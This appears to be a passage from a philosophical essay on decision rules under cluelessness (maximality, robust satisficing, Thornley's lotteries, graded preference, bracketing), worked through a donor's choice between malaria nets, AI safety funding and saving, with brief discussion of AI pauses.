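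The critics add that our influence on the values of future minds might fade as those minds change. If so, long-run effects give us no reason to prefer safety work to acceleration, and we should compare what each does for people in the near future. Faster AI development would bring them cures and wealth sooner. Faster growth might also have lasting effects, for example by leading to a larger population, though this is at least as speculative as a lasting effect on values.

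Supporters of delay can reply that the first people to build superintelligence have an unusual chance to make a lasting difference. They might settle how many conscious machines there will be, or lock in those machines' goals. This is a good reason to doubt that all our influence will fade, but it supports a delay only if people would use the time to make better choices. Considering only near-term effects doesn't always favour acceleration. In Bostrom's model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its level each year, people alive today should want to wait more than nine years.

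### What we could find out

Some of these disagreements are about facts that researchers could investigate within a few years. They could build models with hidden flaws and measure how much extra time and computing power help safety teams find the flaws. They could also check whether a safety method developed on one model still works on the next, which would help decide between an early pause and a late one. Containment tests would show whether a powerful system is dangerous before anyone releases it.

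The pauses of 2026 could also provide evidence. Companies could publish what their staff found and fixed during a pause, and outsiders could check whether progress afterwards was faster than usual or whether competitors gained ground. We would learn little from a few weeks' pause at one company about how rivals would respond to a year-long halt, and no test on today's systems can guarantee that a method will work on much stronger ones. But someone could reasonably conclude from such evidence that a particular pause would lower the risk of losing control over the next few years.

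It would be much harder to learn whether a global enforcement system would give up its power after a pause, since we would have to build one to find out. DiGiovanni would add that a delay could have important effects that nobody has thought of. Even if we could predict what AI will do, people would still disagree about whether to count only those now alive, and about how good a future under AI control would be compared with one under human control.

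## Choosing between nets, AI safety and saving

A donor who cares only about total consequences can buy malaria nets, pay for AI safety research, or invest the money and give it away later. Suppose her representor consists of two probability functions and every weighted average of them. AI safety grants tend to backfire under the pessimistic function and work under the optimistic one.

| Option | Gloomy function | Hopeful function |
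|---|---|---|
| Nets | +30 | −20 |
| AI safety | −50 | +100 |
| Saving | +5 | +5 |

Saving gets 5 units on both functions because she assumes that whoever spends the money later will do a little good with it. Under maximality, she prefers one option to another only if it does better on every function, so she has no preference between any two of the options. If she lives at a decisive time, the gains and losses from AI safety work might both be ten times as large, which would change its row to −500 and +1,000.

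### Acting on a best guess

She could choose one exact probability and maximise expected value. If she gives the hopeful function a weight of 30%, nets are worth 15 units, saving is worth 5 and AI safety is worth −5. At 50%, AI safety is worth 25 and the other two are worth 5 each. She should switch from nets to AI safety when the weight passes 40%.

With stakes ten times as high, she should switch at about 34%, and no increase in stakes lowers the switching point below one third. Believing she lives at a decisive time therefore changes her choice only if her best guess was between a third and 40%. If it was below a third, higher stakes make AI safety look worse. This method always gives her an answer, but the answer depends on whether she picks 50% or 30%, and her evidence may not favour one over the other.

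### Robust satisficing

Engineers and policy analysts often face *deep uncertainty*, in which they lack the evidence to assign probabilities and may not know which variables matter. Robert Lempert and others at the RAND Corporation developed methods for such cases. Analysts often combine these methods with *robust satisficing*, the rule of choosing the option that does acceptably well across the widest range of plausible scenarios. Mogensen and Thorstad examined the rule in a 2022 paper on long-term policy.

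If the donor counts anything above zero as acceptable, saving is acceptable on every function. AI safety is acceptable only when the hopeful function's weight is above one third, and nets only when that weight is below 60%. She should therefore save. If she instead requires at least 20 units, saving is never acceptable, nets are acceptable when the weight is 20% or less, and AI safety is acceptable when it is about 47% or more. AI safety is then acceptable across the widest range of weights. Her choice therefore depends on a threshold that she has to set herself.

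Mogensen and Thorstad discuss two further difficulties. First, comparing the widths of ranges may reintroduce probabilities. To say that AI safety passes on two thirds of the range, we have to treat equal stretches of it as equally important, which is much like treating them as equally probable. Planners can partly avoid this problem when they have good models of something like a river basin, but nobody has such a model of the next million years. Second, it is unclear why she should settle for an acceptable result instead of looking for the best option that is also robust.

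Living at a decisive time makes little difference to this choice. With the threshold at zero, AI safety passes on the same two thirds of the range even when the stakes are ten times higher, because gains of any size are equally acceptable.

Thorstad and Mogensen had suggested that clueless people can rationally use simple rules of thumb that ignore most long-run effects. They also objected that decision rules for imprecise credences permit too many actions. Kollin and colleagues reply that a model of belief doesn't have to produce convenient advice, so this objection is no reason to doubt that imprecise credences describe our beliefs correctly.

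### Ruling options out

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness. It attracted 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, a co-author of *Bracketing Cluelessness*. They gave a first prize of $2,500 and two second prizes of $1,500, but withheld a special prize of up to $50,000 because no essay had changed their minds significantly. All three had already defended cluelessness in print, so their decision to withhold the prize is, on its own, weak evidence that the critics failed.

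Elliott Thornley won first prize with *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*. He imagines a claim about which we are so clueless that our credence ranges from below 1% to above 99%. We can choose a bet that saves 100 people if the claim is true, a bet that saves 100 if it is false, or an action that saves one person for certain. Neither bet is better than the certain rescue on every probability function in the representor, but on each function at least one of the bets is far better. The certain rescue is therefore *nowhere-optimal*, meaning that it is not the best option on any function in the representor.

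Now suppose we toss a fair coin to decide which bet to take. This saves 50 people in expectation on every function, so even under maximality we should prefer the toss to saving one person. More generally, if the representor contains all averages of its functions and there are finitely many options, then any option that is optimal on none of the functions is worse than some lottery over the other options. DiGiovanni's conclusion that we are never justified in preferring one act to another would then be false.

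Saving is nowhere-optimal for the donor, because the better of the other two options is always worth at least 10 units. A lottery with a one-quarter chance of funding AI safety and a three-quarter chance of funding nets is worth 10 on both functions, twice as much as saving. If the good done is proportional to the money, she can divide her gift in the same proportions instead of using a lottery. Thornley's argument therefore rules saving out, whereas robust satisficing with a threshold of zero leads her to save if she must choose a single option.

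The argument also applies to the earlier example of an influential century, in which one act was worth +100 on the first function and −80 on the second, and the other act was worth the reverse. Tossing a coin between them is worth +10 on both functions, so the donor has a reason to prefer the toss to doing nothing. If the losses were as large as the gains, the toss would be worth nothing, however influential the century was.

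When the stakes are higher, it can even be better to give less to AI safety. In the original table, a divided gift beats saving on both functions if between 21% and 31% of it goes to AI safety. With stakes ten times as high, that share has to be between about 2.5% and 4.7%, because a larger share would risk losses that nets couldn't offset. If nets were worth −80 instead of −20 on the hopeful function, no way of dividing the gift would beat saving on both.

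Real donors don't have a table of such values. Thornley proposed a test that compares an act with slight variants. He thought that reflection on our evidence could hardly convince us that giving exactly $5 to Make-A-Wish was better than giving $4.99 and better than giving $5.01, so the $5 gift must be nowhere-optimal. A commenter pointed out that this doesn't follow, since the three gifts might be equally good. Thornley agreed that the test fails. We would have to ask instead whether reflection could ever convince us that the act is at least as good as every alternative, which he admits is much harder to answer.

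He also recommends choosing an act that is uniquely best on at least one function, since no lottery can then beat it on all of them. The simplest way to find one is to ask what probabilities the donor would give if forced, and to maximise expected value using those. This is close to the best-guess method, except that she is only avoiding bad options and can't claim to have found the best one. She could also use a different function for her next decision.

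Clifton liked the argument but thought that being best on one function was very weak support, and he was reluctant to let it override other moral views. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company, for example, might be best on one function and terrible on another, on which the employee should leave and campaign for a pause. He also doubted that we must prefer a coin toss to an option when we know that, however the coin lands, we will have no preference between the result and that option. Anyone who keeps maximality has to accept this consequence, as we saw with *Negative Dominance*. Dividing the gift avoids the problem because it involves no toss, so it seems the most useful part of Thornley's argument for a donor who can find projects whose risks offset each other.

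### Degrees of preference

In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Magnus Vinding objects to maximality itself. Suppose an act's effect could be anywhere from very slightly bad to a million units of good. Under maximality, we have no preference between this act and doing nothing. If a tiny piece of evidence then raises the lower end just above zero, we switch to fully preferring the act. Vinding thinks preferences should come in degrees, so that strong support counts even when it isn't unanimous.

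His essay includes, as an illustration, a simple formula that takes the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges of expected value and divides it by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. A score of 1 or more means the ranges don't overlap. In the donor's table, AI safety has a midpoint of 25 and a half-width of 75, while nets have a midpoint of 5 and a half-width of 25, so AI safety scores 20/100, or 0.2, against nets. With stakes ten times as high, it scores about 0.32, and no increase in the stakes can take it above one third. Vinding would have the donor choose the option with the most support, so she would pick AI safety at either level of stakes, but with little confidence.

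Clifton objects that the formula can reverse its ranking when we add the same background events to both options. In an example from Vinding's reply to him, the representor has four extreme functions:

| Option | Expected values | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
| A with background | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
| B with background | −1, −1, 1, −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |

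A ranks higher without the background and B ranks higher with it, although the background adds the same −1, −1, 1 and 1 to both options. Vinding says that such a reversal may be acceptable if we care about the range of total outcomes. That is hard to believe, because the donor would have to know about suffering she can't affect in distant galaxies to compare nets with AI safety. But he doesn't insist on this formula, and other graded rules might avoid the problem. Clifton himself suggests using the midpoint of the differences between two options, though that rule can rank options in a circle.

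The judges also had broader worries. Mogensen found it unclear what a degree of preference means, since whether to prefer A to B seems to be a yes-or-no question. Clifton and DiGiovanni thought the ends of the ranges might be so vague that we couldn't say which midpoint was higher. Vinding answers that vagueness matters less on his view, because only options with similar scores become hard to rank. This seems right where the evidence clearly leans one way, but if the donor can't say whether AI safety ranges from −50 to 100 or from −100 to 50, she doesn't know which way it leans.

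### Saving for later

Saving was worth 5 units in the donor's table, on the assumption that later people will spend the money well. A similar assumption matters to the question of when to give under MacAskill's definition of influence. If a later time will be more influential in his sense, she should invest now and let the people alive then spend the money.

If her investments grow by 5% a year after inflation, she will have about 2.65 times as much in twenty years. Suppose a dollar would do as much good then as now, unless AI has already settled humanity's future, in which case it would do none. She should then wait only if the chance of AI settling it within those twenty years is below about 62%. Believing that she lives at a decisive time can therefore give her a reason to spend soon, but it doesn't favor AI safety over nets.

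A larger fund doesn't make her less clueless. In the earlier example, where the chance of choosing rightly lay between 40% and 70%, spending now was worth between −0.2 and +0.4 units. If people in twenty years are no better at choosing, saving is worth between about −0.53 and +1.06. Saving is good on every function only if later people have a better than even chance of choosing well on every function, or would keep the money when they don't know how to use it.

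The trustees who eventually spend the savings might well know more than we do, because they will have seen how AI turned out and will have twenty more years of research. But they will also face a long future of their own, perhaps with stranger technology in it. If each generation saves because the next will know more, nobody spends the money. The trustees might also have different values from ours, and the investments could have side effects in the meantime, such as helping to finance chipmakers.

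*Capacity-building* is a broader form of saving. It includes research into which acts do good, and training people or building organisations that can respond to whatever it finds. Vinding favours such work, particularly in forms with a small footprint. He argues that unawareness is a reason to build flexible resources, because they let later people act on considerations nobody has yet thought of.

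DiGiovanni replies that any concrete plan for building capacity will probably have large unintended effects, including on lock-in, and these may matter more than the intended ones. Vinding accepts that the unintended effects are probably large, but thinks they weaken his reasons for building capacity without removing them. The history of the AI safety movement supports DiGiovanni's caution, since people who set out to prepare for advanced AI helped found companies that build it. A small research fund is less likely than a movement to have such effects, but it will also have less capacity to offer later.

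One participant suggested treating the choice between acting and waiting partly as a problem of timing. Some projects become much cheaper as technology improves, as software has with AI, so a donor's money goes further if she waits. But her later donations can't help children who die of malaria in the meantime. She also can't count on cheaper technology later if it depends on expensive work done today. Vinding tentatively favours building capacity, because a rare opportunity is worth little to someone who doesn't know how to use it. He adds that building capacity might itself be the opportunity that won't last.

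### Exploring and then adapting

*The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026), another competition entry, uses computer simulations to argue that people become less clueless by acting. Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the whole essay and the code, while dan.pandori chose the line of argument, checked the work and reproduced the results.

In the first simulation, agents choose repeatedly among ten projects of unknown value, about half of them harmful, and a safe option worth zero. They see noisy results from whatever they try. One agent has imprecise credences and takes the safe option unless a project is better under every probability function in its set. It never tries a project in any of 300 runs, so it learns nothing. A second agent has the same credences but picks at random among the options it can't rule out. It gains about 670 units on average, which is not significantly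 different from the 661 gained by an agent with exact probabilities. As it sees more results, it eventually rules out all but one option.

The second simulation removes the feedback. Agents choose once between two acts and never learn the result. Over 200,000 trials, an agent that acts on an exact but arbitrary best guess does no better than one that tosses a coin. This supports DiGiovanni's argument, which concerns consequences that nobody will observe.

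The third model compares staying in a familiar field, worth 1 unit per period, with entering an unfamiliar one. With probability *p*, the new field is worth 2 units per period. Otherwise the agent loses 50 units in the first period and then returns to the familiar field. Over *T* periods, entering is better if *p* is above 51/(*T* + 51).

| Periods | Required probability of success |
|---|---|
| 10 | 84% |
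| 50 | 50% |
| 100 | 34% |
| 250 | 17% |
| 500 | 9% |

An agent whose credence in success ranges from 15% to 90% should enter if she has 500 periods, because entering is better at every probability in that range. With 100 periods, she has no preference. If AI will settle the future soon, the donor has few periods left to use what she learns, so believing in a decisive time weakens this argument for experimenting.

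DiGiovanni replied that he had never recommended inaction as a default. He added that nobody knows how many periods remain, and that finding some new considerations is much easier than finding all those that could reverse a verdict. The third model also assumes that a mistake causes a fixed loss and that the agent can go back afterwards. This fits the near-term effects of a failed nets programme, but not an AI project that helped to cause a permanent takeover. The simulations are a fair argument for experimenting where results come quickly and mistakes are limited, but fewer projects meet those conditions than the essay suggests.

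### Bracketing

Many people think the donor should buy nets because she knows they help children, and should set aside the effects she can't assess. Kollin and colleagues try to turn this intuition into a decision rule. They divide an act's consequences among *beneficiaries*, which could be people, parts of people's lives, or regions of space and time.

In *bottom-up bracketing*, we compare two acts for each beneficiary separately. We set aside everyone for whom the ranking of the two acts varies between functions, then choose the act with the better total effect on the rest.

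In *top-down bracketing*, we look for groups of beneficiaries for whom we can compare the two acts' total effects. We keep only the groups to which we can't add anyone else without becoming clueless. We prefer one act if it is at least as good for all these groups and better for at least one.

Kollin and colleagues apply both forms of bracketing to Mogensen's choice between nets and a wish. Nets give 10 units to a child who would otherwise get malaria, and the wish gives 1 unit to a sick child. Future people get −100 if natural resources run out and +50 if they don't. The probability that resources run out is 30% with the wish, but could be between 30% and 80% with nets. The wish therefore has an expected value of 6 units, and nets between −60 and +15, so we can't rank them. With either form of bracketing, we set future people aside, compare 10 units with 1, and choose nets.

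Leaving out effects that a donor can't assess is different from caring less about the future. She would fully count people in the year 3000 if she could tell that an act would help them, and she would leave out an effect next year if she couldn't assess it.

### Dominance and cycles

The two forms can disagree. Suppose a hypothesis could have any probability from zero to one, and two acts affect three people as follows:

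| Act and state of the world | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, hypothesis true | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| A, hypothesis false | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| B, hypothesis true | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B, hypothesis false | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

B produces a larger total whether the hypothesis is true or false. But we can't say which act is better for person 2 or for person 3, so in bottom-up bracketing we set both aside and choose A because it is better for person 1. This violates *statewise dominance*, the principle that we should prefer an act whose total is higher in every state of the world. In top-down bracketing we can compare the acts for all three people together, so we choose B. Kollin and colleagues favour top-down bracketing for this reason.

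Top-down bracketing also has an odd feature. If we add a fourth person who gets the same as person 1, a charity that cared only about persons 1 and 2 would choose A, and so would one that cared only about persons 3 and 4. If the two charities merged, they would choose B. Kollin and colleagues accept this, because persons 2 and 3 together provide a strong reason for B that neither provides alone.

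Both forms can also rank options in a circle. We can apply Kollin and colleagues' example to the donor's three options, again with a hypothesis of completely unknown probability:

| Option | People alive now | Later people, hypothesis true | Later people, hypothesis false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| AI safety | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Saving | 0 | 10 | 20 |

When the donor compares nets with AI safety, she can't say which is better for later people, so she chooses nets for the sake of people alive now. She chooses AI safety over saving for the same reason. But saving is 8 or 10 units better than nets for later people, depending on whether the hypothesis is true, and this outweighs the 2 units that people alive now lose. So she ranks nets above AI safety, AI safety above saving, and saving above nets.

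If she has to choose among all three, Kollin and colleagues suggest that she rule out an option only if another option beats both it and everything it beats. This rules out none of the three, so she may choose any of them. Bracketing therefore guides her choice between any two of the options but not her choice among all three.

A trader might exploit someone whose preferences form this circle. Suppose she holds nets, and the trader offers to swap them first for a slightly worse version, then for AI safety, and then for saving, making each new offer only if she declines the last. Reasoning backwards, she sees that at the last step she would choose saving over nets. At the second step she would therefore be choosing between AI safety and saving, and would take AI safety. So at the first step she compares the worse nets with AI safety and takes the worse nets, even though she could have kept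 the better ones by declining every offer.

Kollin and colleagues avoid this by having her first discard any plan that would require her to choose an option with worse total consequences on every function. Saving has a higher total than nets whether the hypothesis is true or false, so she discards both the plan of keeping the nets and the plan of taking the worse ones. She then uses bracketing to choose AI safety over saving. This protects her from the trader, but at the first step she has to act against her ranking of nets and AI safety. Kollin and colleagues are not confident that they have found the best version of bracketing for a series of choices. Theirs may not advise her to gather information that would let her compare more of an act's effects, although that is a main reason for saving.

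### Whether bracketing favours nets

Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favours causes with near-term benefits, because we can usually compare how acts affect people helped soon but usually can't compare how they affect people in the far future. They accept that we might know which lock-in would be good, but doubt that we know which acts lead to it. For example, cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely, and research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone make a weapon.

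A donor who accepts this still has to consider side effects. If saving children certainly led to more chickens living badly on farms, the chickens' suffering would count against nets. If she couldn't weigh it against the children's lives, neither form of bracketing would give her an answer.

Extinction risk can count under bracketing when it threatens people alive now, including the children who would sleep under the nets. A gift of $1 million would save about 180 lives through nets, at around $5,500 each. Suppose the same gift to AI safety lowered the chance that everybody dies in the next few years by at least one in 10 million on every probability function. It would save at least 820 of the 8.2 billion people alive now in expectation, so the donor should choose AI safety if she considers only those people.

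But suppose the gift might do anything from raising the risk of extinction by one in 20 million to lowering it by one in 10 million. The donor then can't say whether it is good or bad for most people alive, so in bottom-up bracketing she sets them aside. The children at risk of malaria remain, because nets help each of them far more than such a small change in extinction risk could, so she chooses nets. Believing that catastrophe is near changes her choice only if she also has evidence that the gift lowers the risk by at least about one in 45 million, at these prices.

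### People who may never exist

*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), the other essay to share second prize, defends the bottom-up form. It argues that our reasons to help come from individual people. In the example with three people, person 1 would object to B, while persons 2 and 3 have no overall reason to object to either act. Choosing B on their behalf therefore seems wrong, even though B has the higher total.

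The essay supports this with an infinite line of people, one at each whole-number level of welfare, negative and positive. If everyone became 100 units better off, there would still be one person at each level, so someone who looked only at how many people were at each level would see no improvement. This shows that it can matter who gets what, but it gives us less reason to reject statewise dominance in a case with three people, where the totals are finite and easy to compare.

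Mogensen doubted that the example with three people supports A. We could use the name Twiggy for whichever person would get 20 units under B. A is then certain to be worse for Twiggy, who has a stronger complaint than person 1. To reject this, we need a reason to count persons 2 and 3, but not Twiggy, as real individuals. Such a reason is easy to find when persons 2 and 3 are already alive, but much harder to find for future people, whom we can often describe only by the circumstances that would produce them.

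Our acts also affect who will exist. Clifton imagines that Alice will have a happy life if we do one thing and will never exist if we do another. If we treat never existing as a welfare of zero, the first act is better for Alice and we have to count her. We would also have to count enormous numbers of other possible people, some better off under each act, and we would probably be clueless about which act is better for them in total. Impartial Partially allows that result in some cases. If one act would certainly save a child from malaria but might also bring a person into existence who would certainly suffer, it seems right that we can't say which act to choose. But if the possible person might be either happy or miserable, we should leave her out of the count and save the child.

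Treating regions of space and time as the beneficiaries avoids the problem, since the same regions exist whatever we do. Clifton thinks this version is much more likely to guide action, but regions don't seem to matter morally in the way that people do. DiGiovanni said the essay had moved him towards the bottom-up form, though he would apply it to moments in people's lives rather than to whole persons. He still doubted that a donor could use the best-motivated versions to decide what to do, because giving to malaria nets seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and we don't know how to weigh one group against the other.
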